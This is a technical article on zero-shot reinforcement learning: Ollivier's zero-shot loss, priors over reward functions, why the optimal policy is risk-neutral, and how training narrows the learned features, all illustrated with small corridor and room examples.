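# Robustness of zero-shot reinforcement learning to uncertainty about the reward function

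## Zero-shot reinforcement learning and its training objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act in an environment by collecting reward, a number it receives after each step that measures how much the step helped with a task. Training usually uses a single reward function, so the agent learns only one task and must be trained again for a new one. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent instead trains without a reward function, using data about how its environment behaves. A user later supplies a reward function, and the agent must act well for it without further learning or planning.

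The reward functions that users will specify are unknown during training. One approach is to assume a probability distribution over them and train for the best average performance under it. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows how to do this for several broad distributions. It also shows that, because an average ignores risk, the policies with the best average may rely entirely on one guess about where the reward lies. Ollivier suggests several remedies, including a penalty on the variance of performance across rewards. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so how much the penalty improves robustness in practice remains an open question.

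### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. Without its reward, it has four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) follows the common convention of treating each reward function as a task.

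The discount factor makes early reward count for more than late reward: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$. The expected return of a policy, also called its value, is the weighted total it can expect from a starting state $s_0$:

$$V_r^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0,\pi\Big].$$

In a corridor of five states numbered 1 to 5, an agent starts in state 3 and can step left, step right or stay. The reward is 1 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the policy walks right to state 5 and stays there, the agent receives no reward at steps 0 and 1 and a reward of 1 at every later step, so the return is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 8.1$.

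The same sum can be organised by place instead of by time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state, or in each set of states $X$:

$$d_\pi(X) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0(X)+\gamma\,p_1(X)+\gamma^2 p_2(X)+\dots\big),$$

where $p_t(X)$ is the probability that the agent is in $X$ at step $t$ if it follows $\pi$ from a state drawn from $\rho_0$, the distribution of starting states. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the shares into a probability distribution. To get the return from it, multiply each state's share by its reward, add up, and divide by $1-\gamma$.

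For training, one more step is useful. The agent learns from a dataset of recorded transitions, and $\rho$ denotes the distribution of states in it. The occupancy density $d(s)$ is the occupancy measure divided by $\rho$, that is, how many times more often the policy visits a state than the data do. Its average under $\rho$ is always 1. If the corridor data cover all five states equally, the policy that walks right has these values:

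| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution $\rho$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Occupancy measure | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Occupancy density $d$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.05 |

Substituting $d\cdot\rho$ for the occupancy measure gives the identity on which most of the later mathematics rests:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}V_r^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

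In the corridor, the right-hand side is $0.2\times 4.05\times 1 / 0.1 = 8.1$, as before. The return now depends on the policy only through $d$ and on the task only through $r$, and it is linear in each. A program can estimate the average using only states drawn from the dataset. This assumes that the data cover every state the policy visits, because the policy has no density in states the data never include. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) requires $\rho$ to be positive in every state.

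### Training without a reward, then acting on one

Zero-shot methods work in two phases. In the first, the agent has only transitions (state, action, next state) without rewards. From these it learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, indexed by a short vector $z$ called the task embedding, and a map $\Phi$ from any reward function to such a vector. In the second, a user specifies a reward $r$, and the agent computes $z=\Phi(r)$ and runs $\pi_z$. The user may give the reward as a formula or as a modest number of states labeled with their rewards. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, call only the formula case truly zero-shot and the labeled-state case few-shot, though in practice both are called zero-shot.

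They also point out that the problem is easy with unlimited computation, because one could list all reward functions up to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. The difficulty is doing this with a $z$ of perhaps a hundred numbers. Researchers call a pretrained family of this kind a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with large language models. Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained one for a simulated humanoid that can imitate a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward without retraining, and *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same algorithm. On standard simulated control tasks, Touati and colleagues had earlier found that the best zero-shot method, given a good dataset, reached an average of 85% of the score of an agent trained on the task's own reward.

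One common way to compute $z$ uses successor features, which Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, extended to a whole family of policies. It begins with $m$ features, functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_m$ of the state, and approximates the reward by a weighted sum of them, $r(s)\approx\varphi(s)^\top z$. The weights come from ordinary least squares over the dataset:

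$$z = (\mathrm{Cov}\,\varphi)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)\varphi(s)],\qquad \mathrm{Cov}\,\varphi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\varphi(s)\varphi(s)^\top].$$

(This covariance matrix is computed without subtracting the mean.) During the first phase, the agent learns the successor features $\psi(s,a,z)$, the expected discounted sum of features if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_z$ afterwards. Multiplying $\psi$ by $z$ gives the expected return for the reward $\varphi^\top z$, and $\pi_z$ picks the action with the largest product. Because $\psi$ and $\pi_z$ are defined in terms of each other, training has to solve for both at once. If it succeeds, $\pi_z$ is optimal for every reward that is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

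If the single feature in the corridor is the position relative to the middle, $\varphi = (-2,-1,0,1,2)$, then $\mathrm{Cov}\,\varphi$ is 2. For the reward of 1 in state 5, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r\varphi]$ is 0.4 and $z$ is 0.2. The agent therefore acts as if the reward were $(-0.4,-0.2,0,0.2,0.4)$ and walks right, which happens to be correct. The method doesn't specify where features should come from, and *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as one of its basic open questions. Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of producing features and got strong scores from one based on the eigenfunctions of the data's transition structure, but erratic scores from most of the others.

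Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced forward-backward representations, which avoid choosing features separately by learning two functions together. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ summarises the future of a state and action under $\pi_z$, and the backward function $B(s')$ summarises the ways of reaching $s'$. Training fits their product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ to the discounted time that $\pi_z$ will spend in $s'$, relative to $\rho$. For a revealed reward $r$, the embedding is $z=\mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]$, and $\pi_z$ takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If the fit is perfect, $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ equals the expected return of $\pi_z$ for $r$, so the policy chooses the best action by its own value function and is therefore optimal. $B$ serves as the features, and $F$ contains their successor features up to a linear rescaling.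 However, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact solution needs an embedding with at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and that with fewer dimensions the predicted values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

### The zero-shot loss

Researchers evaluate all these methods in much the same way: draw test tasks, run the policy chosen for each, and report the mean return. Ollivier's proposal is to train on that very quantity. Write $\beta$ for the reward prior, the distribution over reward functions assumed during training. The zero-shot loss is minus the expected return under it. With $J(z,r)$ for the expected return of $\pi_z$ on the reward $r$, averaged over starting states, that is

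$$\ell_\beta(\Phi,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,J(\Phi(r),r) = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s,\Phi(r))\,r(s)\big],$$

where $d(s,z)$ is the occupancy density of $\pi_z$. Read from the inside out, it describes one round of use: draw a reward, compress it to $z$, run $\pi_z$, and score the result with the original, uncompressed reward. Training minimises the loss over both the embedding map and the policies.

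Ideally, $\beta$ would be the distribution of tasks that users actually bring, but by assumption no one knows it. Without some distribution to average over, "good on new rewards" has no numerical meaning, because a policy that gains on one reward generally loses on another. For example, flipping the sign of a reward turns the best policy into the worst. The designer therefore has to choose a prior over tasks and can only hope that it covers the ones users bring.

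Methods that never mention a prior still tend to contain something like one. Successor features and forward-backward representations both draw random values of $z$ during training, which amounts to practising on made-up rewards, so Di Ventura and colleagues call such training "pseudo reward-free". In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) replaced the usual uniform draws of $z$ with vectors computed from stretches of recorded behaviour and improved zero-shot scores by 20% on average. They argue that in high dimensions a random $z$ mostly rewards things the agent cannot influence, so all policies look alike and there is little to learn from. The study changed the sampling rule in existing algorithms and did not train on Ollivier's loss, but its results suggest that the choice of prior matters in practice.

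In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) used a prior made of equal parts single-goal rewards, random linear functions and small random neural networks. They argued that completely random rewards would be useless because nothing shorter than the whole reward function can represent them. Ollivier takes nearly the opposite view, that even a prior with no structure leads to meaningful embeddings, because the dynamics of the environment supply the structure. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because they concern different training objectives. Frans and colleagues train $z$ to reconstruct the reward itself, and pure noise is hard to compress. The zero-shot loss only requires a $z$ that leads to a good policy, and the same policy may be good for two very different noise patterns.

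### Four priors on a corridor

Ollivier works with four families of priors, all built from quantities that can be estimated from the dataset. Two are dense, meaning nearly every state has some reward, and two are sparse.

The white noise prior treats the reward in each state as an independent draw. Its density is

$$\beta(r)\propto\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|r\|_\rho^2\big),\qquad \|r\|_\rho^2=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,r(s)^2,$$

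which on a finite set of states means a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho(s)$ in each. In the corridor the variance is 5, and a typical draw might be $(2.1,-3.0,0.4,1.7,-0.6)$. Knowing the reward in state 2 says nothing about state 3. The variance grows as the states become finer, so on a continuous line the draws are infinitely rough.

Smoother rewards come from the Dirichlet prior, which has the same exponential form but a different norm:

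$$\|r\|_{\mathrm{Dir}}^2=\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,s_{t+1})\sim\rho}\big(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1})\big)^2+\alpha\|r\|_\rho^2 .$$

The first term penalises jumps in reward between consecutive states in the data. It is zero for constant rewards, so the small positive constant $\alpha$ is needed to limit their size. Suppose the corridor data come from a random walk that steps left or right with equal chance and stays put when it hits an end, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. The ramp $(-2,-1,0,1,2)$ then has a squared norm of 1.0, while the zigzag $(-2,2,-1,1,0)$, which uses the same five numbers, has a squared norm of 6.2. This makes the ramp about 13 times as probable as the zigzag, whereas the two are equally probable under white noise. "Smooth" here means that rewards change little between states that follow one another in the data, which need not be the states that are physically close. Two places a centimetre apart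 with a wall between them seldom follow one another, so the prior links their rewards only weakly.

The goal-reaching prior draws a goal state $s^*$ from $\rho$ and sets the reward to $1/\rho(s^*)$ there and 0 everywhere else. In the corridor, a draw is $(0,0,0,0,5)$ or the same vector with the 5 in another position. On a continuous line, the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero, so with a reward of 1 all returns would vanish. Dividing by $\rho$ keeps the average reward at 1 however fine the states become. It also simplifies the return to $d(s^*)/(1-\gamma)$. Ollivier notes that a user who will only ever ask for goals needs none of this machinery, since the goal itself can serve as $z$. The prior is useful in mixtures with others.

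The scattered sparse prior combines several goals. Draw a number $k$, then $k$ goal states $g_1,\dots,g_k$ from $\rho$ and a random weight $w_i$ for each, positive or negative, and set

$$r = c_k\,\big(w_1\delta_{g_1}+\dots+w_k\delta_{g_k}\big),$$

where $\delta_g$ is the goal-reaching reward for the goal $g$, worth $1/\rho(g)$ at $g$ and 0 elsewhere, and $c_k$ is a scaling factor. With two goals, states 2 and 5, weights $1.2$ and $-0.8$, and $c_k=1/\sqrt2$, the corridor reward is about $(0,4.2,0,0,-2.8)$: somewhere to go and somewhere to avoid. If the weights are standard normal and $c_k=1/\sqrt k$, the prior approaches white noise as $k$ grows. Its mean and covariance in fact agree with those of white noise for every $k$, and the only difference is how few states share out the reward. Which of these priors a designer picks has a strong and partly counter-intuitive effect on the features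 that training produces.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The prior describes uncertainty during training about which task will come. In one sense, this uncertainty ends when the user reveals the reward. Ollivier's analysis assumes that the user then specifies the reward completely and exactly.

The agent, though, acts on $z$ and not on the reward. In the corridor, the reward of 1 in state 5 gave $z=0.2$. A reward of 2 in state 4, with 0 elsewhere, gives $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r\varphi]=0.2\times2\times1=0.4$ and so the same $z$. The agent therefore walks to the right-hand end in both cases. This earns 8.1 under the first reward, the most possible, but only 1.8 under the second, which the agent collects as it passes through state 4. Stopping there would have earned 18. A reward placed only in state 3 has an embedding of 0, the same as no reward at all. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge the equivalent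 limitation for forward-backward representations, which treat any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

Two definitions make this precise. The posterior mean reward is the average of all the reward functions under the prior that share an embedding,

$$r_z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\big[r(s)\,\big|\,\Phi(r)=z\big],$$

and the residual reward is the remainder, $r-r_z$, which $z$ does not determine. Under the zero-shot loss the best $\pi_z$ is simply the optimal policy for $r_z$, whatever the residual may be. How large the residual is depends on the prior and the features together. Five numbers describe a corridor reward and a one-dimensional $z$ fixes one combination of them, so under white noise four dimensions stay free. There are special cases with no residual. If the prior contains only single goals, a feature that takes a different value in every state identifies the goal exactly, and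 on a finite set of states one could in principle afford as many features as states. With a dense prior on a continuous state space, any finite $z$ lumps infinitely many different rewards together.

Adding dimensions reduces this second uncertainty, and Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 were enough for navigation in their experiments. Once the features are fixed, however, the user cannot reduce it by providing more information. Even if the user reports the reward in every state of the corridor without error, the agent still receives only $z=0.2$ and cannot determine whether to stop in state 4.

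## Why the best policy ignores uncertainty about the reward

Under the zero-shot loss, an agent that knows only $z=0.2$ has no reason to hedge, for instance by dividing its time between states 4 and 5, because only the posterior mean reward matters. Ollivier proves this in a few lines, and uncertainty about the reward can matter only if one of the proof's assumptions fails.

### From many rewards to one

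Fix an embedding $z$ and a policy $\pi_z$. The policy visits the same states whatever the reward turns out to be, so its return is linear in the reward: doubling the reward doubles the return, and the return for the sum of two rewards is the sum of the two returns. The agent also receives nothing but $z$, so it runs this one policy for every reward with that embedding. The average over those rewards can therefore move inside the formula for the return:

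$$\mathbb{E}_{r|\Phi(r)=z}\,J(z,r)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[d(s,z)\,\mathbb{E}_{r|\Phi(r)=z}\,r(s)\Big]=J(z,r_z).$$

A policy's average return over the rewards equals its return on the average reward. The policy for each $z$ can be chosen independently, so the loss is smallest when each $\pi_z$ is optimal for its posterior mean reward $r_z$ (Ollivier's Proposition 2).

Suppose the prior contains just two equally likely reward functions for the corridor, one that gives 1 in state 5 and one that gives 2 in state 4. Both have the embedding 0.2, and the average of the two reward functions is $(0,0,0,1,0.5)$.

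| Policy from state 3 | Return if the reward is 1 in state 5 | Return if the reward is 2 in state 4 | Average of the two returns | Return on the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to state 5 and stay | 8.1 | 1.8 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Walk to state 4 and stay | 0 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The last two columns match, as they must. The best policy stops in state 4, even though it earns nothing half the time. A policy that split its time between the two states would earn something under either reward, but would average less than 9.

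The best policy never needs to be random either. Once $r_z$ replaces the many possible rewards, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single known reward, which always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) cites the stronger classical result that even a policy with a memory of past states cannot do better. A random policy can match a deterministic one if several actions are equally good, but it cannot outperform it. Noise in the computation of $z$ doesn't change this, because it only enlarges the set of rewards that could have produced the observed $z$, and the same averaging applies to the larger set.

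The loss therefore depends on the prior only through the posterior means and the distribution of $z$. Adding a large random disturbance to every reward in the prior would change neither the loss nor the best policies, as long as the disturbance has mean zero and leaves $z$ unaffected.

### The average reward under a Gaussian prior

To use the proposition, one has to know $r_z$. Ollivier's Proposition 3 supplies it for the white noise prior when the agent computes $z$ by ordinary least squares:

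$$r_z(s)=z^\top\varphi(s).$$

Successor-feature agents already train their policies for this reward. Proposition 3 shows that, for given features, doing so is the best they can do on average if the rewards are white noise. It also shows that $z$ should be drawn in training from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $(\mathrm{Cov}\,\varphi)^{-1}$. In the corridor, $z$ then has a variance of 0.5.

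The prior density depends only on the norm of the reward and falls as the norm grows. Knowing $z$ restricts the reward to a flat slice through the space of reward functions. The density on this slice is symmetric around the point closest to zero, so the mean reward on the slice is the one with the smallest norm. Every reward on the slice equals $z^\top\varphi$ plus a part that is orthogonal to the features and so does not affect $z$. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding this part can only increase the norm, so the mean reward is $z^\top\varphi$.

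In the corridor, the reward with $z=0.2$ and the smallest norm is $(-0.4,-0.2,0,0.2,0.4)$, whose squared norm is 0.08. A reward of 1 in state 5 has a squared norm of 0.2, with 0.08 from this projection and 0.12 from the part that the agent misses. A reward of 2 in state 4 has the same projection but a squared norm of 0.8, so the missed part contributes 0.72.

Proposition 4 extends the result to any Gaussian prior $\beta(r)\propto\exp(-\tfrac12\|r\|_K^2)$, where $K$ stands for the choice of norm, provided that the agent uses the same norm to compute the embedding:

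$$z=C^{-1}\langle r,\varphi\rangle_K,\qquad C_{ij}=\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle_K,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_K$ is the inner product belonging to the norm. The posterior mean is again $z^\top\varphi$, and the proof is the same because it uses only the geometry of the norm. The Dirichlet prior from the corridor is an example. With its inner product, the reward of 1 in state 5 has the embedding 0.24 and the reward of 2 in state 4 has the embedding 0.04. The two rewards no longer coincide, though the agent still walks right for both.

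The formula fails if the norms do not match. With a Dirichlet prior but an ordinary least-squares embedding of 0.2, the posterior mean in the corridor is about $(-0.39,-0.23,0,0.23,0.39)$, which is not a multiple of the feature. The difference is small here, but computing it requires inverting the norm's matrix, which has one row per state.

The formula can fail much worse when the prior is not Gaussian. Ollivier's counterexample is the goal-reaching prior with a feature that identifies every goal exactly, such as the position in the corridor. A goal in state 4 means a reward of $(0,0,0,5,0)$, which gives $z=0.5$, and the posterior mean is the reward itself. The formula instead gives $(-1,-0.5,0,0.5,1)$, which sends the agent to state 5. The agent collects 4.5 on the way through state 4, but would have collected 45 by staying there. Proposition 2 still holds, and the best policy is still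 the optimal one for $r_z$, but the formula gives the wrong $r_z$.

Most current agents use the shortcut anyway. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for behavioural foundation models. Forward-backward representations almost use it. Ollivier's result suggests training their policies for the reward $z^\top(\mathrm{Cov}\,B)^{-1}B$, but in practice the policies follow the forward function $F$, and the two agree only if $F$ has been learned perfectly.

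Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that least squares often selects a poor policy from such a family. If most states have low rewards, the regression fits those states well and may underrate the few with high rewards. They kept the trained policies and adjusted $z$ so that high-reward states still ranked above low-reward ones. This improved performance on 42 of 45 dense-reward tasks for a simulated humanoid, although success on one maze task with forward-backward features fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. These gains don't contradict Proposition 3, which takes the map from rewards to embeddings as given, because Tu and colleagues changed that map to use details of the reward that least squares discards.

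### A gamble and a sure thing

Proposition 2 has an uncomfortable consequence when two places have nearly the same average reward. For example, suppose an agent is in a hall, one step from a room on the left and one step from a room on the right. It has compressed the user's reward to $z$. Among the rewards that share this $z$, the left room gives either 4 or $-2$ per step, with equal probability, and the right room always gives 0.99. The hall gives 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted reward for going to a room and staying there is nine times the room's reward per step.

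The left room thus returns 36 or $-18$, with a mean of 9, and the right room returns 8.91 for certain. If the agent goes left with probability $p$, its expected return is $8.91+0.09p$, which is largest at $p=1$. The best policy therefore always goes left, accepting an even chance of a return of $-18$ to gain 1% on average. Replacing 4 and $-2$ with 400 and $-398$ would not change the policy, because the mean would still be 1. Lowering the mean to 0.98 would make the agent always go right. Ollivier calls such policies "sharp", meaning that they head for the maximum of $r_z$ and stay there if they can.

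Large spreads are not unusual under these priors. In the corridor with white noise and $z=0.2$, the reward in state 5 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the agent goes there despite a 41% chance that the reward is negative. In state 3 the feature is zero, so the embedding carries no information about the reward, which has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The agent treats this state as if it were known to have a reward of exactly 0.

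Maximising the average reward still allows a policy to hedge by choosing a compromise, but only if the compromise has the highest mean. Suppose that, given $z$, two rewards over three rooms are equally likely, $(1,0,0.6)$ and $(0,1,0.6)$. Their average is $(0.5,0.5,0.6)$, so the best policy goes to the third room, even though that room is not the best choice under either reward. If the third room's reward were 0.49 instead of 0.6, the best policy would go to one of the other two rooms, where the reward is either 1 or 0.

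The method can be this bold despite being Bayesian because the prior and the embedding only determine what the agent believes about the reward. How much it should give up to avoid a bad outcome is a separate preference, set by the plain average in the zero-shot loss. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates the two by applying a utility function $U$ to the return before averaging over beliefs. If $U(x)=x$, the agent is indifferent to risk. If $U$ is concave, losses weigh more than equal gains and the agent becomes risk-averse. With $U(x)=-10e^{-0.1x}$, which belongs to the family used in that paper, the left room scores about $-30.4$ and the right room $-4.1$, so the ranking reverses even though the beliefs are unchanged.

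Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, illustrate why an agent's beliefs alone do not determine how it should act. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on. Both are uncertain, but a mistake by the car would be far more serious. Brown and colleagues call optimising for the mean reward risk-neutral and warn that it can be too optimistic. Their method adds an explicit term for the worst outcomes. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also treats risk as a separate criterion, after presenting results that all concern expected return.

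Minimising average regret also leads to the same policy as maximising average return. Regret is the gap between the return a policy earns and the best return possible for the same reward. That best return varies from reward to reward, but the agent's choice of policy does not affect it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) reached the same simplification in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, where an agent infers the reward from an expert's behaviour and many rewards fit that behaviour. The policy with the least average regret over those rewards is the optimal policy for their average, or centroid.

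### When uncertainty does matter

The argument holds only if the objective is linear in the return. Ollivier notes that it fails when the loss includes the variance over rewards. In the two-room example, going left only half the time cuts the variance to a quarter and lowers the expected return by just 0.045. With a penalty on variance, a mixture can therefore beat both pure choices, and $r_z$ no longer contains enough information to find it.

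The argument also assumes that the policy does not change in response to the rewards the agent receives. An agent that sees its reward at each step could try the left room, stay if the reward is 4, and cross to the right room if it is $-2$. This would earn 36 in the good case and about 5.4 in the bad one, for an average of 20.7 instead of 9. Trying the left room would be worthwhile even if its reward were 3 or $-3$, with a mean of 0, since the average would still be 15.8. Uncertainty would then be a reason to go left, because the agent could stay if the reward was good and leave if it was bad. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot and Lefort, 2026) study agents that learn the reward by acting in this way.

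When an agent gets repeated attempts, a random policy can be better than a deterministic one, even if the agent can't change its policy between attempts. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it. In the paper's general model, the agent must produce a target trajectory $\tau^*$, a sequence of states and actions. It knows only the probability $p(\tau)$ that each trajectory $\tau$ is the target, and it keeps trying with the same policy until it succeeds.

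If the policy produces the target with probability $\pi(\tau^*)$ on each attempt, it needs $1/\pi(\tau^*)$ attempts on average. The quantity to minimise is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau^*\sim p}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(\tau^*)}\Big]=\sum_\tau\frac{p(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)},\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)=1.$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another must bring no gain, so the derivative $-p(\tau)/\pi(\tau)^2$ has to be the same for every trajectory. This gives

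$$\pi(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{p(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}\sqrt{p(\tau')}}.$$

Suppose that the cookie is in the left jar with probability 80%. With a single attempt, the chance of success is $\sum p\,\pi$, which is linear in $\pi$, and the agent should always open the left jar. With unlimited attempts, the square-root rule sends it to the left jar two times in three:

| How the agent chooses a jar | Average number of attempts |
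|---|---|
| Always left | infinite |
| Left 80% of the time, matching the odds | 2 |
| Left 67% of the time (square-root rule) | 1.8 |
| Left first, then right (requires memory) | 1.2 |

This result comes from the change in score. Learning plays no part in it, because the policy is the same on every attempt. A policy that never opens the right jar loses a 20% chance of success under the single-attempt score, but needs an infinite number of attempts under the score that counts attempts.

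*Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits the square-root rule to Sundaresan, who derived it for guessing without memory. Snider also derived it in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target* (2010), for a searcher who draws locations at random. If the target is in one place with probability 99% and in another with probability 1%, a searcher who looks in each place with those probabilities needs 2 looks on average. A searcher who follows the square-root rule looks in the likelier place about 91% of the time and needs 1.2 looks on average.

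The last row of the jar table points to the result's main limitation, which is that Eysenbach and Levine assume the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes one drug after another until the patient recovers, but a real doctor would remember which drugs had failed. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether such memory matters with a program that had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. Standard training produced a deterministic policy, which repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely on new pictures. Versions that switched to random guesses after an error, or worked through the labels by elimination, did better. Ghosh and colleagues showed that elimination is the best strategy overall, and that the square-root rule is best for an agent without memory.

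Eysenbach and Levine also connect their rule to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used method that rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. With the reward set to $\tfrac12\log p(\tau)$, the method yields the square-root policy, provided that the environment allows some policy to produce trajectories in those proportions. In their experiment on ten small problems with five options each, the method converged to the policy with the fewest expected attempts. But Ghosh and colleagues proved that a bonus for randomness can lead to arbitrarily poor results if it is chosen without regard to the agent's uncertainty. In the example of the two rooms, a standard bonus on the initial choice would send the agent left about 52% of the time, because the expected returns of 9 and 8.91 are so close. It would do the same if the left room were certain to be worth 1.

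## How maximising expected return narrows the features

For fixed features, the policy with the best average return goes where $z^\top\varphi$ is largest. If the features are also trained to increase this average, policies and features reinforce each other, and under Gaussian priors both may come to depend on the reward at very few states. Ollivier calls such features overspecialised, but proves that they are optimal for this objective.

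### One loss for policies and features

If the prior is Gaussian and the agent computes $z$ with the matching norm, the posterior mean reward is $z^\top\varphi$, and $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and covariance $C^{-1}$, where $C$ is the matrix of inner products between the features. Substituting both facts into the zero-shot loss gives Ollivier's Theorem 6:

$$\ell_\beta(\Phi,\pi)=-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s,z)\,z^\top\varphi(s)\big]}{1-\gamma},\qquad z\sim N(0,C^{-1}),$$

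where $d(s,z)$ is again the occupancy density of $\pi_z$. The reward function no longer appears. A program can therefore minimise the loss without ever drawing a reward, which matters for white noise on a continuous space, where no program could draw one.

Minimising the loss alternates between two steps:

1. For each $z$, train $\pi_z$ to visit states where $\varphi^\top z$ is high.
2. Adjust $\varphi$ to raise $\varphi^\top z$ at the states that $\pi_z$ visits.

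The second step makes the visited states even more attractive when the first step is repeated. Ollivier describes this as a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. The covariance keeps the features from growing without limit, because doubling every feature multiplies $C$ by four and halves the typical $z$, leaving $\varphi^\top z$ unchanged. Only a feature's relative sizes in different states matter, so raising it where the policies go is equivalent to shrinking it everywhere else.

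The five-state corridor, with white noise rewards and $\gamma=0.9$, shows the loop at work. With the position feature $(-2,-1,0,1,2)$, the agent walks to state 5 if $z$ is positive and to state 1 if $z$ is negative, for an average return of about 9.6. Now keep these two policies and look for the feature that suits them best. Write $d_+$ and $d_-$ for their occupancy densities. The average return is proportional to

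$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\varphi(s)\,(d_+(s)-d_-(s))\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\varphi(s)^2]}},$$

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is largest when $\varphi$ is proportional to $d_+-d_-$. In the corridor, that gives $(-9,-1,0,1,9)$. The average return rises to 10.3. The ends of the corridor used to weigh twice as much as their neighbours and now weigh nine times as much. Because the same two policies are also optimal for the new feature, the loop stops there.

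### The match with VISR

VISR, a practical algorithm from *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, used almost the same loss six years before Theorem 6. It came from research on diversity, in which an agent learns to behave in many distinguishable ways. The agent draws a random vector $w$, which corresponds to $z$, and follows a policy that depends on it. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to infer $w$ from the states the policy visits, and the policy earns reward for visiting states that make $w$ easier to infer. This raises the mutual information between $w$ and the states, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

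VISR uses a Von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions, as its discriminator. Up to a constant, the log-probability of $w$ given a state is then $\varphi(s)^\top w$, which is also the policy's reward. In each round, the algorithm draws $w$, trains the policy on $\varphi^\top w$, runs it, and raises $\varphi^\top w$ at the states it reached. Ollivier points out that these are the steps for minimising the loss of Theorem 6 under white noise, although VISR was not designed to maximise average performance on later tasks.

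VISR and Theorem 6 differ in normalisation. VISR scales $w$ and the feature vector of every state to length 1, because otherwise the size of $\varphi$ alone would change its loss. Theorem 6 leaves $\varphi$ free and adapts the distribution of $z$ to it. This difference has a large effect on narrowness, although Ollivier calls it slight. A vector of length 1 cannot be zero, so VISR cannot leave any state out of its features. A single feature can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so it can only divide the states into two groups.

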